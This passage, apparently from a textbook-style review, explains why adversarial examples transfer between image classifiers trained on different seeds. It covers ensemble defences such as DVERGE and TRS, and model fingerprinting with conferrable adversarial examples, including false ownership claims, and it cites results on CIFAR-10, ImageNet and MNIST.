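The linear calculation for two classifiers also explains why additional networks help. Write the weights of each network trained on the same data as c + e, where c is common to all seeds and e is one seed's own error, with an expected squared length of u. If an attacker averages k source networks, their errors partly cancel, leaving a squared error of u/k. The target still has its own full error, so

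cosine ≈ |c|² ÷ √((|c|² + u/k) · (|c|² + u))

The table sets both |c|² and u to 1.

| Source networks averaged | Cosine with a new target | Length needed, relative to the target's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 times |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.73 times |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.55 times |
| 15 | 0.68 | 1.46 times |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.41 times |

The cosine stays below 1 because averaging the sources gives no information about the target's own error. But a modest increase in the cosine can make an attack succeed. For example, if the perturbation budget for an image is 1.6 times the minimum needed to fool the target, an attack computed on two networks fails and one computed on five succeeds.

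Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, express the same idea in terms of probability. They assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and weight decay, but not the random choices made in training. To the attacker, the target's weights θ are then a random draw from all the weights that training could have produced. The best perturbation is the δ within the budget that minimises

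average over θ of P(true label y, given x + δ and θ)

Nobody can compute this average over every possible network, so the attacker has to estimate it from a sample. An ordinary transfer attack uses a single network. Separately trained networks are the ideal sample because the same random process produced the target, but training each one takes a lot of compute.

Gubri and colleagues therefore take many sets of weights from one long training run. The learning rate repeatedly jumps and then falls, and towards the end of each cycle the method adds random noise and saves several versions of the network. In theory, these versions approximate the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. The argument depends on ordinary training also sampling roughly from this distribution, which experiments support but have not proved.

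The next table shows how often the basic iterative attack fooled a new network of the same architecture, counting only images that network had classified correctly. The max-norm budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 of the brightness range for MNIST.

| Source | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Fully connected network, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 58% | 78% | 35% |
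| 2 networks | 74% | 85% | 36% |
| 5 networks | 93% | 95% | 43% |
| 15 networks | 98% | 98% | 45% |
| Versions saved from one long run | 91% | 93% | 41% |

Every attack took 50 steps and used one network at each step, so attacks with larger samples of networks did not run longer. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the separately trained sources differed from the target only in seed. The ImageNet target came from a public library and may have had a slightly different training recipe. On MNIST, success levelled off at about 45%, perhaps because the other images needed a larger perturbation even in the best shared direction.

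On ImageNet, the versions saved from one run were as effective as four to six separately trained networks and took 2.5 to 3.5 times less computation to train. With a Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, they reached 92% success, compared with 62% for 15 separate networks. This gap arose mostly because the separate networks had gradients of practically zero on 59% of the test images, which left the attack with no direction to follow. When the attack carried momentum from step to step, the 15 separate networks reached 94%, slightly more than the versions from the single run.

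Averaging an attack over seeds also made it more effective against other architectures. On CIFAR-10, an attack computed on one PreResNet-110 fooled a Wide ResNet on 48% of images and a VGG-16 on 22%. Using four PreResNet-110s raised those rates to 73% and 38%, so some of the weaknesses shared across seeds are also shared with other convolutional networks.

### Training an ensemble to fail differently

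A defender could also combine several networks, but this does not help if they differ only in seed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, averaged the predicted probabilities of three, five or eight ordinary ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and attacked each ensemble with examples computed on other ordinary ensembles. At a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, accuracy was 9.6% with three networks, 9.4% with five and 9.7% with eight. At 0.03, or about 8 levels, it was 0% for all three sizes. The test was strict, because an image counted as correct only if the ensemble resisted all 30 adversarial versions of it. Still, the lack of improvement with size fits the linear picture, in which averaging the networks removes their separate errors but leaves their shared weakness.

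DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. It starts with networks that have had ordinary training and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick two training images, x and x_s, where x_s has the label y_s.
2. For each member i, slightly change x_s until one of the member's layers responds to it as it does to x. The result is the image z within the budget around x_s that minimises |fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)|², where fᵢ is the layer's output.
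3. Train every other member to give this changed image the label y_s.

The changed image still looks like x_s to a person, but member i responds to it as it would to x. The third step therefore trains the other members not to respond to the brittle patterns that member i uses. Adversarial training discourages a network from using any brittle pattern, whereas a DVERGE member can keep such patterns, and the accuracy they provide, as long as the other members rely on different ones.

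With three members, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. Yang and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods. Under ADP, which encourages members to differ in the probabilities they give to the less likely labels, 60–70% of examples transferred. Under GAL, which penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

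DVERGE did not always keep transfer low between members of larger ensembles. In one five-member ensemble, 79% of the examples computed on one member fooled another, and 48% of those computed on the second fooled the first. Yang and colleagues do not explain this.

The table gives the accuracy of eight-member ensembles, with all attacks at a budget of 0.03.

| Training method | Clean images | Attack from ordinary ensembles | Attack from ensembles trained by the same method | Own-network attack |
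|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

DVERGE kept most of the accuracy on clean images and protected much better than ADP or GAL against attacks computed on ordinary ensembles. But its accuracy under attack fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attacker also trained a DVERGE ensemble. The members of one ensemble may have different weaknesses, but a second ensemble trained in the same way shares many of them. Against an attack computed on the ensemble itself, DVERGE kept only 10.7% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for adversarial training. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher accuracy on clean images than adversarial training alone,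 but somewhat less resistance to attacks computed on the ensemble itself.

The protection also slows training. Three members took 10.5 hours to train with DVERGE on one graphics processor, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

*TRS* (2021) trains the members of an ensemble to have diverse gradients and to respond smoothly to changes in the input. In its comparison of ensembles, only TRS and DVERGE kept transfer between members low. DVERGE was slightly better against FGSM with small perturbations. With very large perturbations of up to 0.4 on MNIST, TRS kept more than 85% accuracy under transferred attacks, while DVERGE kept 20.2%. One likely reason is that a smoother network has smaller gradients, which limit the damage from a perturbation in any direction.

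Other ensembles pick one member at random for each input, so an attacker cannot know which network will classify it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested such ensembles trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS, using three ResNet-20s each. An attack designed for randomized ensembles lowered accuracy more than a standard attack did in all three cases, and by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS. Low transfer between members can make an ensemble look safer than it is, because an attacker can search for a perturbation that works on several members at once.

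### Recognising an extracted copy

Weaknesses specific to one model can help its owner recognise copies. A customer with query access to a commercial network can train a new network on its answers, which is called model extraction. The owner must then distinguish this copy from a network that a competitor trained independently for the same task. Ordinary adversarial examples are poor evidence because they often fool both networks.

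Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for examples that transfer only to copies. They call an example conferrable if extracted copies give it the same wrong label t as the source and independent networks do not:

conferrability = P[extracted copy gives t] × (1 − P[independent network gives t])

Such examples can exist because an extracted copy learns from the source's answers, including its mistakes. In the linear picture, the copy learns the common part c and some of the source's own error e, while an independent network learns c with a new error. The search resembles Nakkiran's method for building examples that do not transfer, except that these examples must still fool extracted copies.

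To find these examples, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 extracted copies and 18 independent networks, all ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. They searched for perturbations that separated the two groups and kept examples with a conferrability of at least 0.95. An owner can send these examples, called a fingerprint, to a suspect network and count how often it gives the same labels as the source. With perturbations of up to 0.025 of the brightness range, the method classes a network as a copy if at least 75% of the labels match.

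The examples were much less selective on networks not used in the search. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, new extracted copies matched the source's label on 85% of examples and new independent networks on 42%, for a conferrability of 0.49. Raising the budget to 0.15 increased the match rates to 98% for copies and 75% for independent networks. Lukas and colleagues suggest that searching with more than 36 networks would help.

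A match rate of 42% between independent networks is high for a test that requires a particular wrong label. One reason is that the source network often mistakes a fingerprint image for a similar class, such as a cat for a dog, and another network is likely to make the same mistake. The search also accepted whichever wrong label the source gave instead of choosing one in advance. Lukas and colleagues found that independent networks matched less often when they were trained on CINIC, a related image collection, instead of CIFAR-10, so training on the same images appears to increase shared weaknesses here too.

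The fingerprint can work despite this overlap because it combines many examples. If 100 examples succeeded or failed independently, chance would typically change a network's match rate by at most about 5 percentage points. The gap between copies and independent networks was about 30 points at a budget of 0.025. In the main test, every extracted copy matched the source more often than any independent network did, giving an AUC of 1.0. An earlier method, IPGuard, reached 0.63. Like a minimum-distance attack, it uses examples very close to the source's decision boundary. Extracted copies matched only 17.6% of them, compared with 16.3% for independent networks.

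The perfect score comes from testing at most ten networks of each kind. If one in ten independent networks matched the source as closely as a real copy does, a sample of ten would contain no such network 35% of the time. An owner would need a much larger test to use a fingerprint as legal evidence.

The fingerprint survived many attempts to remove it. Lukas and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the copy kept at least 85.55% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the source model. Further training, deleting up to 80% of the weights, and extracting the model into a different architecture all failed to remove the fingerprint. It also survived when up to half of the labels used to train the copy were true labels rather than the source model's predictions.

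Two methods did remove the fingerprint. A copy adversarially trained from scratch matched only 15% of it at a budget of 0.025, and such copies averaged 89.8% accuracy on clean images. This fits the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which adversarial examples transferred weakly from ordinary to adversarially trained networks. The other method was further training a network, pretrained on small ImageNet pictures, on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the source. That network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, so it may have needed too few updates to pick up the source's particular errors. The fingerprint survived when the attacker had only CINIC images.

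### False accusations

A dishonest owner can use transfer to accuse an innocent competitor of copying. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that the method of Lukas and colleagues relies on the owner to search for examples that don't fool independent networks. If the owner omits that part of the search, the examples are ordinary transferable ones, and an independent network that they fool looks like a copy.

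Liu and colleagues tested false ownership claims under conditions that were hard for the accuser. The accuser had to register the examples before the competitor's network existed, and the two networks were trained on disjoint samples from the same distribution. The false claims therefore depended on weaknesses shared by networks trained on disjoint data. In realistic settings, they succeeded against all five ownership tests in the study, including the fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues. The accused models included Amazon's Rekognition image service and networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

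Requiring a higher match rate would make false claims harder, but more real copies would go undetected. A judge could instead try the accuser's examples on several independently trained networks. If those networks give the same wrong labels, the examples are weak evidence of copying.

*FIT-Print* (2025) attributes false claims of copying to fingerprints that accept any wrong label, and proposes requiring specific chosen outputs instead. When a simulated dishonest accuser used extra independent models to improve transfer, the fingerprint's error rate on other independent models hardly changed, so the accuser gained little. This protection depends on targeted attacks transferring poorly, but Nakkiran's ordinary targeted attacks often transferred between CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in seed.
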